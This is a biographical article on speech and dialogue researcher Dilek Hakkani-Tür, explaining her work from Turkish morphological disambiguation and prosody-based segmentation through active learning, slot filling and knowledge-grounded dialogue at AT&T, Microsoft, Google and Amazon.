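# Dilek Hakkani-Tür: a research career from Bilkent University to Alexa AI and the University of Illinois

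## Education in Ankara and a thesis on modeling Turkish, to 2000

Dilek Hakkani-Tür is a computer scientist who works on speech and language processing, and above all on getting machines to hold conversations. She studied in Ankara, spent more than twenty years in research laboratories, and joined the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign as a professor of computer science in 2023. Her page at the university's computing school, Siebel School's *Dilek Hakkani-Tur*, gives her degrees and earlier posts:

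- 1994: BSc, Middle East Technical University
- 1996: MSc in computer engineering, Bilkent University
- 2000: PhD in computer engineering, Bilkent University
- 2001–2005: AT&T Labs-Research
- 2006–2010: International Computer Science Institute (ICSI)
- 2010–2016: Microsoft Research, as a principal researcher
- 2016–2018: Google Research, leading a dialogue research team
- 2018–2023: Amazon Alexa AI, as a senior principal scientist

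### The systems she works on

Suppose a person tells a booking program, "I want to fly to Boston on Friday." Automatic speech recognition turns the recording into text. Spoken language understanding then identifies what the speaker wants (a flight) and the details the program needs (Boston, Friday). Finding the words that supply those details is called slot filling. A dialogue system carries on the conversation over several turns, keeping track of what the person has said and asking for the missing departure city. Booking a flight this way is task-oriented dialogue, as opposed to open-ended chat.

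Speech recognition also depends on a language model, which assigns probabilities to sequences of words. Given a sound signal A, the recognizer looks for the word sequence W with the highest probability P(W | A). By Bayes' rule, that is the W that maximizes

P(W) × P(A | W)

An acoustic model supplies P(A | W), the probability of those sounds if the speaker said those words. The language model supplies P(W), which favors likely sentences over unlikely ones that sound the same.

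In the 1990s the standard language model was the n-gram. A trigram model, for instance, predicts each word from the two before it. It divides the number of times all three words occurred in sequence in the training text by the number of times the first two did. In her doctoral thesis, *Statistical Modeling of Agglutinative Languages*, Hakkani-Tür (2000) noted that a vocabulary of 20,000 words allows 8 trillion different triples. No training text comes close to covering them. Smoothing techniques reserve a little probability for triples that never appeared, but they cannot replace real counts.

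### From grammar to statistics

Her first research at Bilkent went in the opposite direction, from meaning to words. Her master's thesis, *Design and Implementation of a Tactical Generator for Turkish* (Hakkani, 1996), presented a program that produces Turkish sentences. Kemal Oflazer was her principal advisor and İlyas Çiçekli her co-advisor. Turkish endings mark the grammatical role of each word, so words can change places to shift the emphasis. *Ben okula gittim* means "I went to school," while *Okula ben gittim* means "It was me who went to school." *Tactical Generation in a Free Constituent Order Language*, a paper by Hakkani, Oflazer and Cicekli on the same generator, described how the program orders the parts of a sentence. It uses a default order when it has no information about topic or focus. When it has that information, a finite-state machine (a set of states with permitted moves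 between them) rearranges the parts to suit.

The generator worked from a grammar, but Hakkani-Tür turned to statistical methods for her doctorate. Her thesis acknowledgments suggest that the change came from a visit to Johns Hopkins University, where Frederick Jelinek, David Yarowsky and Eric Brill introduced her to statistical language modeling. She also visited SRI International, a research institute in California, where she discussed her work with Elizabeth Shriberg, Andreas Stolcke and Kemal Sönmez. Stolcke gave her the language modeling toolkit she used in her experiments.

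Oflazer also supervised the doctorate, and many of the tools and methods it used were his: the analyzer that lists every possible reading of a Turkish word, the scheme for dividing a word into smaller groups, and the program that suggests corrections for misspelled words.

### Too many words to count

Turkish is agglutinative, meaning it builds words by adding suffixes to a root. By Hakkani-Tür's count, a noun yields 33 different forms with one suffix, 490 with two and 4,825 with three. In a million words of Turkish newspaper text she found 106,547 distinct words, compared with 33,398 in an English collection of the same size. At ten million words the figures were 417,775 and 97,734. Most Turkish word forms therefore appear too rarely for their counts to be very informative.

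The effect shows in perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next word. A perplexity of 100 is equivalent to choosing among 100 equally likely words. After training on ten million words, a trigram model scored 108.5 on new English text and 1,084 on new Turkish text. Some of this tenfold gap is expected because one Turkish word often means as much as an English phrase. Hakkani-Tür also attributed the gap to the many words in the test text that never appeared in the training text.

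Her main test was morphological disambiguation, which means choosing the right reading of each word in its sentence. The form *izin*, for example, can mean "of the trace", "your trace" or "permission". For English, a program can usually do the equivalent job with fewer than a hundred part-of-speech tags. Such tags are inadequate for Turkish words like *sağlamlaştırmak*, "to strengthen". Its root is an adjective, its middle is verbal, and the whole word acts as a noun, so any single tag loses information. If a program tags it only as a noun, an adverb that modifies the adjective inside it has nothing to attach to.

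Hakkani-Tür's answer was to keep the whole analysis but cut it wherever a suffix derives a new word from the old one. The resulting pieces are inflectional groups, a representation that Oflazer had described in 1999. *Sağlamlaştırmak* has four:

| Part of the word | Inflectional group | Meaning so far |
|---|---|---|
| sağlam | Adj | strong |
| -laş | Verb+Become | become strong |
| -tır | Verb+Caus+Pos | cause to become strong |
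| -mak | Noun+Inf+A3sg+Pnon+Nom | to cause to become strong, as an infinitive |

The labels in the last row mark a singular infinitive in the nominative case with no possessor. A million words of text contained 10,531 different complete tags, not counting roots, but only 2,194 different groups. Groups therefore occur more often than complete tags, so their counts are more reliable.

### The model and its test

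Hakkani-Tür, Oflazer and Gökhan Tür presented the method at the COLING conference in 2000, in *Statistical Morphological Disambiguation for Agglutinative Languages*. Gökhan Tür was a fellow Bilkent student. His thesis under Oflazer, *A Statistical Information Extraction System for Turkish*, is dated 2000, as is hers.

Write tᵢ for the analysis of word i, rᵢ for its root and gᵢ,ₖ for its k-th inflectional group. The winning model sets

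P(tᵢ | tᵢ₋₂, tᵢ₋₁) = P(rᵢ | rᵢ₋₂, rᵢ₋₁) × ∏ₖ P(gᵢ,ₖ | last group of word i−2, last group of word i−1)

The model multiplies the probability of a root given the two previous roots by the probability of each group given the last groups of the two previous words. This relies on two assumptions. The first is that roots and groups vary independently, which the authors knew to be only roughly true. The second is that the earlier groups in previous words can be ignored, because Oflazer had observed that a Turkish word, with minor exceptions, connects to a later word through its last group.

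For example, in the phrase *kırmızı kazaklı adam*, "the man with a red sweater", *adam* can be the root *adam*, "man", or the root *ada*, "island", with a suffix meaning "my". The root term measures how probable each root is after the roots *kırmızı* (red) and *kazak* (sweater). The group term measures how probable a plain noun and a possessed noun are after two words that both end in an adjective group. The program multiplies the terms and chooses the best analyses for the whole sentence at once with the Viterbi algorithm, a standard method for finding the most probable path through a set of alternatives.

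The training text, from a Turkish daily newspaper, contained about 650,000 words in unambiguous stretches and 32,000 words disambiguated by hand. On a test text of 2,763 words, the model got 93.95% right, compared with 91.34% for a baseline that treated everything after the root as one indivisible tag. Two more elaborate models, which also used the preceding group within the same word, did worse than the simple one, at 92.87% and 92.94%. Longer histories need more data than was available. In a journal version under the same title, Hakkani-Tür, Oflazer and Tür (2002) compared four models, and the simplest still came first with the same score.

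These percentages make every system look more accurate than it was at choosing between analyses, because only 935 of the test words had more than one. If all the errors fell among those words, the model chose correctly about 82% of the time and the baseline about 74%. This gain is clearer than the headline figures suggest, but it amounts to about 72 words from a single newspaper. The hand-labeled text mattered more than the choice of model, since the simple model reached only 88.21% without it.

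About half of the remaining errors involved the wrong root or the wrong part of speech for the root. Others involved distinctions that grammar alone cannot settle, such as whether the pronoun *o* means "he", "she" or "it", or whether a capitalized word at the start of a sentence is a name. When Hakkani-Tür and colleagues stopped counting such cases as errors, accuracy rose to 95.07%, slightly higher than that of earlier Turkish systems that used hand-written rules.

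In the thesis, Hakkani-Tür also tried maximum entropy models, which combine many small clues while assuming as little as possible about everything else. They scored 89.93% on the same test. The comparison was not quite even, because she had left the roots out of these models to keep them small enough to train.

### Where smaller units helped and where they did not

In the thesis, Hakkani-Tür then applied the idea to speech recognition. A recognizer built at Bilkent returned ten ranked candidates for each word. It used no language model and required speakers to pause after every word. The top-ranked candidate was correct for 60.83% of the 1,361 test words. The correct word was among the ten candidates for 79.41%, so reordering them could not raise accuracy above that figure.

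The model based on inflectional groups reached only 64.35% accuracy on this task. Many candidates had several possible analyses, all of which entered the search. Hakkani-Tür got better results with a cruder method that used the first four letters of each word as a stand-in for the root and the last three as a stand-in for the suffixes, with a trigram model for each. This method needs no analyzer or labeled text. After training on one million words, with tuned weights, the prefix-suffix model reached 69.95%, compared with 68.15% for a trigram model of whole words.

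With twenty million words of training text, the prefix-suffix model rose to 71.35%, the best result in the thesis. The whole-word model, which used weights carried over from the smaller run, fell to 61.09%. More text should not normally hurt a language model so badly, so the one-million-word comparison is a more reliable guide to what the smaller units contributed.

In spelling correction, by contrast, the whole-word model did better than the prefix-suffix model in every test. Hakkani-Tür scrambled letters at random in 10% or 20% of the words in the same test text and used each model to choose among the proposed corrections. In one of the harder versions, after training on twenty million words, the whole-word model scored 94.26% and the prefix-suffix model 92.94%. The candidates here differ by only a letter or two, and if the difference is in the middle of a long word, a model that uses only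 the beginning and end of the word cannot detect it. The prefix-suffix model is better suited to candidates that look quite different from one another, as the recognizer's did.

A later master's thesis, *Prefix suffix based statistical language models of Turkish*, followed up on the speech result. The underlying question of what to count when there are too many words still arises in current language models, which have replaced trigram models and break words into subwords. *Optimal Turkish Subword Strategies at Scale* (2026) treats how to break up words as a core design decision for Turkish. *Morpheus* (2026) proposes a splitter that follows Turkish morphology, because the usual splitters follow corpus statistics and fail on Turkish.

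### Finding sentences in the melody of speech

The visit to SRI led to work on English as well. A speech recognizer outputs a stream of words without the full stops and paragraphs that later processing needs. In *Prosody-Based Automatic Segmentation of Speech into Sentences and Topics*, Shriberg, Stolcke, Hakkani-Tür and Tür (2000) tried to recover sentence and topic boundaries from prosody, the timing and melody of speech.

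They used two collections of recordings: Broadcast News, consisting of news programs, and Switchboard, consisting of conversations between two people. At every gap between words a program measured the pause, the lengthening of the last syllable, the jump in pitch across the gap and the distance of the speaker's voice from its usual floor. A decision tree, which asks a series of questions about such measurements, turned them into a probability that a boundary lay there. A language model estimated the same probability from the words. The simplest way to combine the two was a weighted average:

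P(boundary | words, prosody) ≈ λ × P(boundary | words) + (1 − λ) × P(boundary | prosody)

with λ tuned on separate data. The other way was a hidden Markov model, in which each unseen state (boundary or no boundary) generates both the words and the prosodic measurements. For sentences, the percentages of wrongly labeled gaps were:

| Speech and transcript | Words only | Prosody only | Best combination | Always "no boundary" |
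|---|---|---|---|---|
| News, correct transcript | 4.1 | 3.6 | 3.3 | 6.2 |
| News, recognizer output | 11.8 | 10.9 | 10.8 | 13.3 |
| Conversation, correct transcript | 4.3 | 6.7 | 4.0 | 11.0 |
| Conversation, recognizer output | 22.8 | 22.9 | 22.2 | 25.8 |

On news, the prosodic model did better than the language model, although it was trained on 700,000 words of speech and the language model on 130 million words of text. "Prosodic" is a slightly loose label, however, because changes of speaker accounted for 42% of the questions in the model's decision tree for news, and the program had been told who was speaking. Pitch still helped, since removing it raised the prosodic model's error on correct news transcripts from 3.6% to 3.8%.

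The gain was largest for topic boundaries in the news. On an error measure where always answering "no boundary" scores 0.3, words alone scored 0.19, prosody alone 0.17 and the two combined 0.14. Announcers tend to drop to the bottom of their pitch range when they finish a story, and the tree relied heavily on this.

In conversation, the lengthening of final syllables was the most useful prosodic cue, but prosody alone predicted boundaries poorly. Many boundaries could be identified from words in the transcripts, such as "I", that often open a sentence. This advantage disappeared when the text came from the recognizer, which got 46.7% of the words wrong. The hidden Markov model combined the evidence better on correct transcripts, while the weighted average did better on recognizer output. Shriberg and colleagues suggested that this was because a recognition error corrupts the words and the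 timing measurements together, while the hidden Markov model treats them as independent.

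## AT&T Labs, ICSI and Microsoft, 2001 to 2016

Statistical methods like those in Hakkani-Tür's thesis depend on speech or text that people have transcribed or labeled, which is slow and expensive to produce. Much of her work over the next fifteen years, at three laboratories, aimed to reduce the amount of such data these methods need.

Her first job was at AT&T Labs-Research, where she was assigned to work on semi-supervised learning, in which a system trains partly on its own output. She also decided to try active learning, in which the system chooses the examples that people should label. The idea was already known in machine learning, but few people in speech processing used it. In an interview with the IEEE Signal Processing Society, she recalled that her mentors were supportive but that the broader team resisted, because the motto at the time was "there is no data like more data". Asked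 about her favorite publications, she named the ones on active learning.

### Choosing which calls to transcribe

Her partner in this work was Giuseppe Riccardi, an AT&T colleague who worked on language modeling and dialogue systems. Their recordings came from How May I Help You?, an AT&T system that let callers explain in their own words what they wanted. In 2003 Riccardi and Hakkani-Tür, in *Active and Unsupervised Learning for Automatic Speech Recognition*, described the procedure:

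1. Train a speech recognizer on a small set of transcribed utterances. (An utterance here is one answer from a caller.)
2. Run the recognizer on the untranscribed utterances and give each word a confidence score, an estimate of the probability that the word is right.
3. Score each utterance by the mean confidence of its words.
4. Send the utterances with the lowest scores to human transcribers.
5. Add the new transcripts to the training set and retrain.
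6. Repeat until word accuracy on a separate set of recordings stops improving.

Suppose someone says "I lost my card" and the recognizer scores the four words 0.9, 0.4, 0.8 and 0.3. The mean is 0.6, so this utterance goes to a transcriber before one with a mean of 0.95. Transcribing speech that the recognizer already gets right would probably improve it little, whereas a low score often indicates a new word or an unfamiliar phrase. In the experiments, the recognizer's vocabulary grew faster with this method than with random selection.

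The confidence scores came from the recognizer's lattice, a network of alternative transcriptions. At the threshold where the two error rates were equal, the program rejected 22% of the correct words and accepted 22% of the wrong ones.

Riccardi and Hakkani-Tür also used the recordings that nobody transcribed. For these they took the recognizer's own output and discounted it for likely errors. Instead of counting how often a word sequence occurred, their n-gram model added up confidence scores:

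C(w₁ … wₙ) = Σ cₙ

The sum covers every occurrence of the sequence in the recognizer's output, and cₙ is the confidence in its last word. If "my account balance" came up four times, with confidences of 0.9, 0.9, 0.7 and 0.3 in "balance", it would count as 2.8 occurrences rather than 4. The program then added these discounted counts to the full counts from human transcripts.

With random selection, the recognizer needed about 4,000 transcribed utterances to get 66.5% of the words right. With active learning, it needed about 2,500, or 38% fewer. When it also used the untranscribed recordings, it needed only 1,000 transcribed utterances, 75% fewer than with random selection. The untranscribed recordings helped most at the start, and active learning accounted for more of the gain as transcripts accumulated.

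The experiment used one corpus, and the recognizer ranked the candidates only once, at the start, rather than after each retraining. The savings are in the amount of speech, not hours of work, and speech that is hard for a recognizer may also take a person longer to transcribe.

### A later test at Amazon

Riccardi and Hakkani-Tür followed the 2003 work with a 2005 journal paper, *Active Learning: Theory and Applications to Automatic Speech Recognition*. A test at Amazon, two years before Hakkani-Tür joined the company, gives some idea of how well the method works on other data. In *Active and Semi-Supervised Learning in ASR*, Drugman, Pylkkönen and Kneser (2016) wrote that the 2005 paper and another early study had reported 60% savings in transcription costs, but that later results had not agreed with the 2005 paper's. They ran a simulation on about 600 hours of German voice searches that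 Amazon had already transcribed. They trained a recognizer on 50 hours chosen at random, then used its confidence scores to select from the other 550.

This recognizer misrecognized only about 12.5% of words before any selection, so it had less room to improve than AT&T's. Even so, 100 more hours of low-confidence speech did slightly better than 300 hours chosen at random. Drugman and colleagues estimated that this cut transcription costs by about 70%.

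Most of the benefit came from the language model, the only part that Riccardi and Hakkani-Tür had retrained in 2003. Compared with random selection, the selected speech lowered the error rate by about 2% in relative terms when used to train only the acoustic model, and by 5.3% when used to train only the language model.

However, the gain in the language model depended on the untranscribed recordings. Searches that are difficult for a good recognizer are not typical, and a language model predicted new text less well when only those were added than when a random sample was added. Drugman and colleagues corrected this bias by adding machine transcripts of the remaining recordings. At AT&T, low-confidence utterances had been useful without this correction, possibly because the recognizer there made so many mistakes that the calls it had difficulty with were fairly typical.

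### Understanding customers' calls

To route a call, a program must also work out what the caller wants. It learns to do this from utterances that people have labeled, for example as "request account balance", so labeling is an expense in addition to transcription.

Hakkani-Tür applied active learning to these labels with Gökhan Tür and Robert Schapire, who is best known for his work on boosting, a technique that combines many weak rules into an accurate classifier. *Combining active and semi-supervised learning for spoken language understanding* (2005) describes their method, in which people label the utterances the classifier is least confident about and the classifier labels the rest. They tried adding the machine-labeled examples to the human-labeled training data. They also tried starting from the model trained on human labels and extending it with the machine-labeled examples, which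 were given their own weight.

Active learning alone gives the classifier too many unusual calls, while training it only on its own confident labels gives it too many easy ones. The researchers tested a combination of the two, which uses every call, on a system for AT&T customer care and concluded that it could reduce human labeling significantly. AT&T applied for a European patent on the method in February 2005, with Hakkani-Tur, Schapire and Tur as the inventors.

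AT&T also sold call handling to other companies under the name VoiceTone. According to Speech Technology's *AT&T Introduces AT&T VoiceTone Service*, the service determined the intent of a customer's request, and a company could use it for some or all of its customer service calls. Each new client had different products, and its customers called for different reasons, so AT&T needed a way to set up the language understanding quickly.

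Gupta, Tur and colleagues (2006), including Hakkani-Tür and Riccardi, described three ways of doing this. They represented an utterance by its predicates and arguments (roughly, the action and the things involved in it), so that "I want to pay my bill" and "my bill needs paying" would have similar representations. They let developers combine hand-written rules with rules learned from data, and they used active learning to build the classifiers and adapt them when callers' requests changed. They evaluated the system on two VoiceTone applications already in service.

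### Sentence boundaries at ICSI

In 2006 Hakkani-Tür moved to ICSI, in Berkeley, California. There she returned to finding sentence boundaries in a speech recognizer's output, a problem she had worked on during her visit to SRI. She and her colleagues again used both words and prosody, this time to reduce the need for labeled data.

In *Multi-view semi-supervised learning for dialog act segmentation of speech*, Guz, Cuendet and colleagues (2010) started with a small set of meeting recordings in which people had marked the boundaries between dialog acts. The simplest way to use additional, unmarked recordings is self-training. A classifier marks the boundaries, and the examples it labels with the highest confidence are added to its training data. This can reinforce the classifier's mistakes.

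In co-training, two classifiers label training examples for each other. Here, one uses only the words and the other only the prosody. When a speaker's pitch drops before a long pause, the prosodic classifier can confidently mark a boundary, even if the word classifier has rarely encountered the surrounding words. The word classifier then learns from that example. Where the words are clear but the prosody is ambiguous, the prosodic classifier can learn from the word classifier. This works only if each classifier can identify many boundaries on its own.

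The scores are F-measures, which combine the share of true boundaries that a program finds with the share of its proposed boundaries that are correct. With only a small set of human labels, a classifier that used both words and prosody scored 69.8%. The semi-supervised methods raised this to 74.2%, and co-training gave the best results. The word-only classifier improved by 26% in relative terms and the prosody-only classifier by 11%. The word classifier probably gained more because a small labeled set contains only a fraction of the words people use in meetings but plenty of pauses and changes in pitch.

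Two other papers from these years dealt with similar problems. *The ICSI+ Multilingual Sentence Segmentation System* (2006), listed by the International Speech Communication Association, extended the work beyond English, and its co-authors included Elizabeth Shriberg and Yang Liu. Hakkani-Tür wrote *Any Questions? Automatic Question Detection in Meetings* (2009), listed by RankDBLP, with Kofi Boakye and Benoît Favre.

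### Cortana and search clicks

Hakkani-Tür joined Microsoft in 2010 and worked on the technology behind Cortana, the voice assistant introduced with Windows Phone 8.1. Larry Heck had started the effort in 2009. His team built the first prototypes and trained engineers for the product group, then moved to Microsoft Research to work on later generations of the technology. Microsoft Research's *Anticipating More from Cortana* lists Hakkani-Tür, Tür and Andreas Stolcke among the key researchers in the early work, but does not describe their individual contributions.

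An assistant has to handle many more subjects than a call center does. AT&T could pay people to label calls about phone bills, but labeling examples for films, restaurants, flights and every other subject people might ask about would cost far more. Microsoft could also use data from its search engine, Bing. In their talk *Beyond voice recognition*, Stolcke, Hakkani-Tür and colleagues presented feedback from web searches and clicks as the way to extend Cortana from common requests to rare ones.

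Clicks can partly replace human labels because they give a clue to what a query means. If people who search for "Casablanca showtimes" usually click on pages about films, "Casablanca" is probably a film title rather than a city. In *Towards Unsupervised Spoken Language Understanding*, Tur, Hakkani-Tür and colleagues (2011) applied this evidence to slot filling. Earlier methods had used search data to compile lists of names, such as film titles. The researchers instead took whole queries from the logs, automatically labeled the relevant words and used the result to train a separate model for each slot. These models could provide a starting point when no hand-labeled data existed, or improve a system that already had some.

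Typed queries differ from speech, however. People type "casablanca showtimes" but may say "Can you tell me when Casablanca is playing tonight?" A model trained on queries learns many names but much less about the spoken sentences people use them in.

### Slot filling with recurrent networks

The best-known paper of her Microsoft years, *Using Recurrent Neural Networks for Slot Filling in Spoken Language Understanding* (2015), concerned the model used for slot filling. It had eleven authors. Georgia Tech's *Heck Wins IEEE SPS Best Paper Award* (2021) lists them as Grégoire Mesnil, Yann Dauphin and Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montréal; Tür, by then at Apple; and seven others from the Microsoft work, including Hakkani-Tür, Heck and Li Deng, a specialist in speech recognition.

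Slot filling becomes a labeling task if every word gets exactly one label. For a flight request, the labels might be:

| Word | Label |
|---|---|
| flights | none |
| from | none |
| Boston | departure city, first word |
| to | none |
| New | arrival city, first word |
| York | arrival city, continued |
| on | none |
| Friday | date, first word |

The separate label for a continued name lets the program treat "New York" as one city and not two. A list of city names would be enough to find Boston and New York, but the program needs the words "from" and "to" to decide which is the departure city.

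A recurrent neural network reads the sentence one word at a time and carries forward a memory of what it has read. In its simplest form, it computes

hₜ = f(U xₜ + V hₜ₋₁)

P(label of word t) = softmax(W hₜ)

Here xₜ is a list of numbers that represents the current word, hₜ₋₁ is the memory after the previous word and hₜ is the updated memory. Training sets the weights U, V and W. The function f keeps the values within limits, and softmax turns the final scores into probabilities that add up to one. When the network reaches "Boston", its memory still contains information about "from", so it can choose the label "departure city".

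The memory is especially useful when the important word is further away. In "from somewhere near Boston", the word just before "Boston" is "near", which does not show whether Boston is the departure city or the destination. Later words can matter too. In "Boston to New York on Friday", nothing comes before "Boston", and only the "to" after it identifies it as the departure city. The authors therefore designed networks that used both earlier and later words.

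The standard method at the time was the conditional random field, which chooses the most probable sequence of labels for the whole sentence, using clues defined by researchers. On ATIS, a widely used collection of spoken requests for flight information, the recurrent networks had an error rate about two percentage points lower. That was a substantial gain, because systems already labeled most of the ATIS slots correctly. But ATIS covers only air travel, so a good score on it is limited evidence of how well a method would work in an assistant that handles many subjects.

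Georgia Tech, where Heck had studied and was chair of an advisory board, described the paper as one of the earliest and most cited in a series of deep-learning advances in language understanding. The networks still learned from hand-labeled sentences but made better use of the labels, which the work on search clicks had tried to do without.

### Fellowships and paper prizes

Hakkani-Tür received two fellowships and at least three paper prizes for her research in these years. The prizes appear in the IEEE Signal Processing Society's Best Paper Award list and ISCA's awards list.

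| Year | Honor | Paper or citation |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 | ISCA award for the best paper in *Speech Communication*, 2004–2006 | Tür, Hakkani-Tür and Schapire on active and semi-supervised learning |
| 2008 | IEEE Signal Processing Society Best Paper Award | Riccardi and Hakkani-Tür on active learning for speech recognition |
| 2014 | IEEE Fellow | "for contributions to spoken language processing" |
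| 2014 | ISCA Fellow | For advancing spoken language processing, "especially for human/human and human/machine conversational understanding" |
| 2020 | IEEE Signal Processing Society Best Paper Award | Mesnil and colleagues on recurrent networks for slot filling |

Her university biography also mentions a prize from the European Association for Signal Processing (EURASIP). This may be the 2007 award under another name, since *Speech Communication* is a joint journal of EURASIP and ISCA, according to ISCA's *Speech Communication Best Paper Awards* (2026).

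The wording of the IEEE citation comes from IEEE's awards booklet (IEEE, 2014), and the wording of the ISCA citation comes from ISCA's list of fellows. "Human/human" conversation fits the meeting recordings at ICSI, and "human/machine" fits the call systems at AT&T and the assistant at Microsoft. ISCA had already elected Deng a fellow in 2011, and it elected Riccardi in 2017.

Douglas O'Shaughnessy, who chaired the IEEE's committee on speech and language, nominated Hakkani-Tür for the IEEE fellowship. She was at San José airport, on her way to Microsoft's headquarters in Redmond, when she read the email saying she had been named a fellow. "It was the most exciting moment in my research career," she told Knies in *Two from Microsoft Research Named 2014 IEEE Fellows*.

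## Google Research and Amazon Alexa AI, 2016 to 2023

Hakkani-Tür led a dialogue research team at Google Research from 2016 to 2018. There she worked on the lack of training data for new tasks. A dialogue system learns from whole conversations in which every turn has a label, and a new task has no such conversations because nobody has yet talked to a system that performs it.

Researchers usually collected dialogue data with the Wizard-of-Oz method, in which one paid crowd worker plays the user, another plays the system, and others label the conversation. Shah, Hakkani-Tür and colleagues (2018), in *Building a Conversational Agent Overnight with Dialogue Self-Play*, objected that this method is expensive, produces labeling errors and may miss situations the finished system will face. They had two programs generate the conversations instead, and people then rewrote them.

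### Dialogue self-play

The method works as follows:

1. A developer supplies a list of slots (for cinema tickets: film, theatre, date, time and number of tickets) and a connection to a database of showings.
2. The program invents a user with a goal and a manner of speaking. The user may insist on a comedy, merely prefer one, or want a film that the database does not contain. Some users give all their wishes at once and others give them one at a time.
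3. A simulated user and a simulated system exchange codes such as "inform(date=tomorrow)". The system follows fixed rules: it collects preferences, searches the database, makes an offer, lets the user change the request and completes the booking.
4. Templates turn the codes into stilted English. This is the outline of a dialogue.
5. Crowd workers read the whole outline and rewrite each turn in natural language.
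6. Two other workers check each new sentence. If either thinks the meaning has changed, the program drops it.

In one outline, the simulated user's request begins "Book movie with name is Inside Out and date is tomorrow". A crowd worker rewrote it as "I want to buy 2 tickets for Inside Out for tomorrow." Labeling the new sentence takes almost no manual work, because the program generates the meaning first and only has to find "Inside Out" in the worker's version and mark it as the film. This fails when a worker changes "between 5pm and 8pm" to "some time in the evening", and people then have to mark the words by hand. Shah and colleagues suggested active learning, which Hakkani-Tür had studied at AT&T, as another way to catch such cases.

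The whole process can take less than eight hours. The team released about 3,000 dialogues, roughly three quarters of them about restaurant reservations and the rest about cinema tickets. Relative to its size, the restaurant training set had nearly three times as many different transitions from one coded turn to the next as DSTC2, a popular collection of conversations on the same subject.

Such ratios favor small collections, since repetition builds up as a collection grows, and the new set had only about half as many turns as DSTC2. But it also had more different transitions in total, roughly 1,640 to DSTC2's 1,150. Its vocabulary was slightly smaller, at about 920 different words to DSTC2's 980.

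In the restaurant dialogues, crowd workers rated the users' sentences 4.66 out of 5 for naturalness. They rated the system's turns 4.72 for clarity but 4.26 for doing the best thing in the situation. Shah and colleagues did not report how well a system trained on these dialogues served real customers.

They acknowledged that a simulated user can only behave in ways its programmers built in, but argued that a commercial assistant mainly needs to handle the expected requests reliably and can learn the rest from real users once it is in service. Self-play later became easier to set up. In *Bootstrapping LLM-based Task-Oriented Dialogue Agents via Self-Talk* (2024), large language models generate their own training conversations, and the paper cites the Google work as a forerunner from before such models could converse.

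The method suited tasks that amount to searching a database and filling in a form. Shah and colleagues excluded questions whose answers are in ordinary text, and these questions became one of Hakkani-Tür's main subjects at Amazon.

### Replies with a source

She joined Amazon Alexa AI in 2018 as a senior principal scientist. Much of her work there concerned knowledge grounding, which means basing a system's reply on a retrieved text or database entry. Kim, Eric and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Domain APIs*, a paper she co-wrote, give an example. A user asks for a train from King's Lynn to Cambridge, and the system finds one in its database. Then the user adds, "I also need to bring my dog. Do they allow pets?" The database has no entry about pets, so the system goes through three steps:

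1. A classifier decides whether the database can deal with the latest turn. Here it cannot.
2. A second classifier compares the conversation with each entry in a collection of frequently asked questions. It selects one that reads, "We happily welcome dogs and cats up to 20 pounds."
3. A language model receives the conversation and the selected entry, and writes, "Yes, you can travel with your dog up to 20 pounds."

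If U is the recent conversation and K the collection of passages, the last two steps are

K* = {k in K : f(U, k) = 1}

reply = g(U, K*)

where f is the classifier that judges relevance and g is the language model. K* can contain several passages. Later in the same conversation, the user asks whether either of two hotels takes dogs. The Gonville does, possibly for a fee, and the Lensfield does not, so a full answer needs a passage about each. The wording of the question is nearly the same as before, and only the earlier turns show that it now concerns hotels.

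### Topical-Chat and the Alexa Prize

Hakkani-Tür's group first applied grounding to open-ended chat. In September 2016, Amazon had announced the Alexa Prize, a competition for university teams to build socialbots, programs that chat with Alexa customers about any topic. *Conversational AI* (2018) gives the long-term goal as a 20-minute conversation. At the 2018 finals, three judges listened while a person talked to each bot. The conversation officially ended when a majority of the judges signaled that it should, according to *Advancing the State of the Art in Open Domain Dialog Systems* (2018), which Hakkani-Tür co-wrote. Alexa users talked to socialbots that used her team's grounded language models, according to the Siebel School.

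The competition also showed what people wanted to talk about. *Topical-Chat* (Gopalakrishnan, Hedayatnia and colleagues, 2019) used 300 popular subjects from users' conversations with the bots. Hakkani-Tür was the last of its eight authors. For each subject, the team gathered the opening of its Wikipedia article and eight to ten "fun facts" from Reddit, and they added 3,088 Washington Post articles.

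Pairs of crowd workers read a selection of this material and then chatted for at least 20 turns. Some pairs read the same selection, while in others each person had facts the other lacked. Earlier collections had often made one person the expert, but here either could inform the other. The collection contains 11,319 conversations with 248,014 turns. *Interactive Evaluation of Dialog Track at DSTC9* (2022) describes a competition that used it because it was the largest collection of its kind known to the organizers.

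Gopalakrishnan and colleagues trained small Transformers, the type of neural network behind today's large language models, to continue these conversations. Some versions received a sentence from the reading material and others did not. Two people judged each reply in 150 conversations:

| Source of the reply | Comprehensible | On topic | Use of the knowledge (0 to 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 99% | 93% | 1.92 |
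| Model without knowledge | 87% | 60% | 0.08 |
| Model with knowledge | 78% | 69% | 0.63 |
| Model with knowledge, first trained on books | 71% | 66% | 0.80 |

Knowledge kept the replies closer to the topic but made them harder to understand. The test was also easier than real use, because the program chose the sentence by comparing each candidate with the reply a person had given, and a live system has no such reply.

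*A Closer Look into Automatic Evaluation Using Large Language Models* (2023) used human ratings of 360 replies in conversations from the Topical-Chat dataset to study large language models as graders.

### Competitions on documents and reviews

For task-oriented dialogue, Kim and colleagues built on MultiWOZ 2.1, which Hakkani-Tür had helped to correct, a collection of written conversations about hotels, restaurants and trains. Crowd workers inserted 9,072 questions that the database could not answer and wrote replies using 938 FAQ entries. One classifier recognized such questions with 99.8% accuracy. A second ranked the right passage first 83.4% of the time, compared with 51.1% for a standard word-matching method.

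The replies came from GPT-2, an early language model that is very weak by current standards. Crowd workers compared replies written with and without the passage. They found the reply written with the passage more accurate in 22.6% of cases and the one written without it more accurate in 17.0%, and had no preference in the rest. This gain was small, given that the passage contained the answer. Kim and colleagues concluded that the collection needed more varied facts that a model could not simply memorize in training.

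They then opened the problem to others through the Dialogue System Technology Challenge (DSTC), a series of public research competitions. Kim, Eric and colleagues (2021), in the competition report *Beyond Domain APIs*, again with Hakkani-Tür, received 105 entries from 24 teams. The training data had grown to about 22,000 questions. Half of the test questions concerned San Francisco, a city absent from the training data, and some of those came from spoken conversations. Three crowd workers scored each finalist's reply from 1 to 5 for accuracy, meaning agreement with the correct passage, and for how naturally it continued the conversation:

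| Source of the reply | Accuracy | Appropriateness | Right passage ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 4.59 | 4.45 | n/a |
| Winning team | 4.39 | 4.39 | 92.4% |
| Organizers' baseline | 3.72 | 3.94 | 62.0% |

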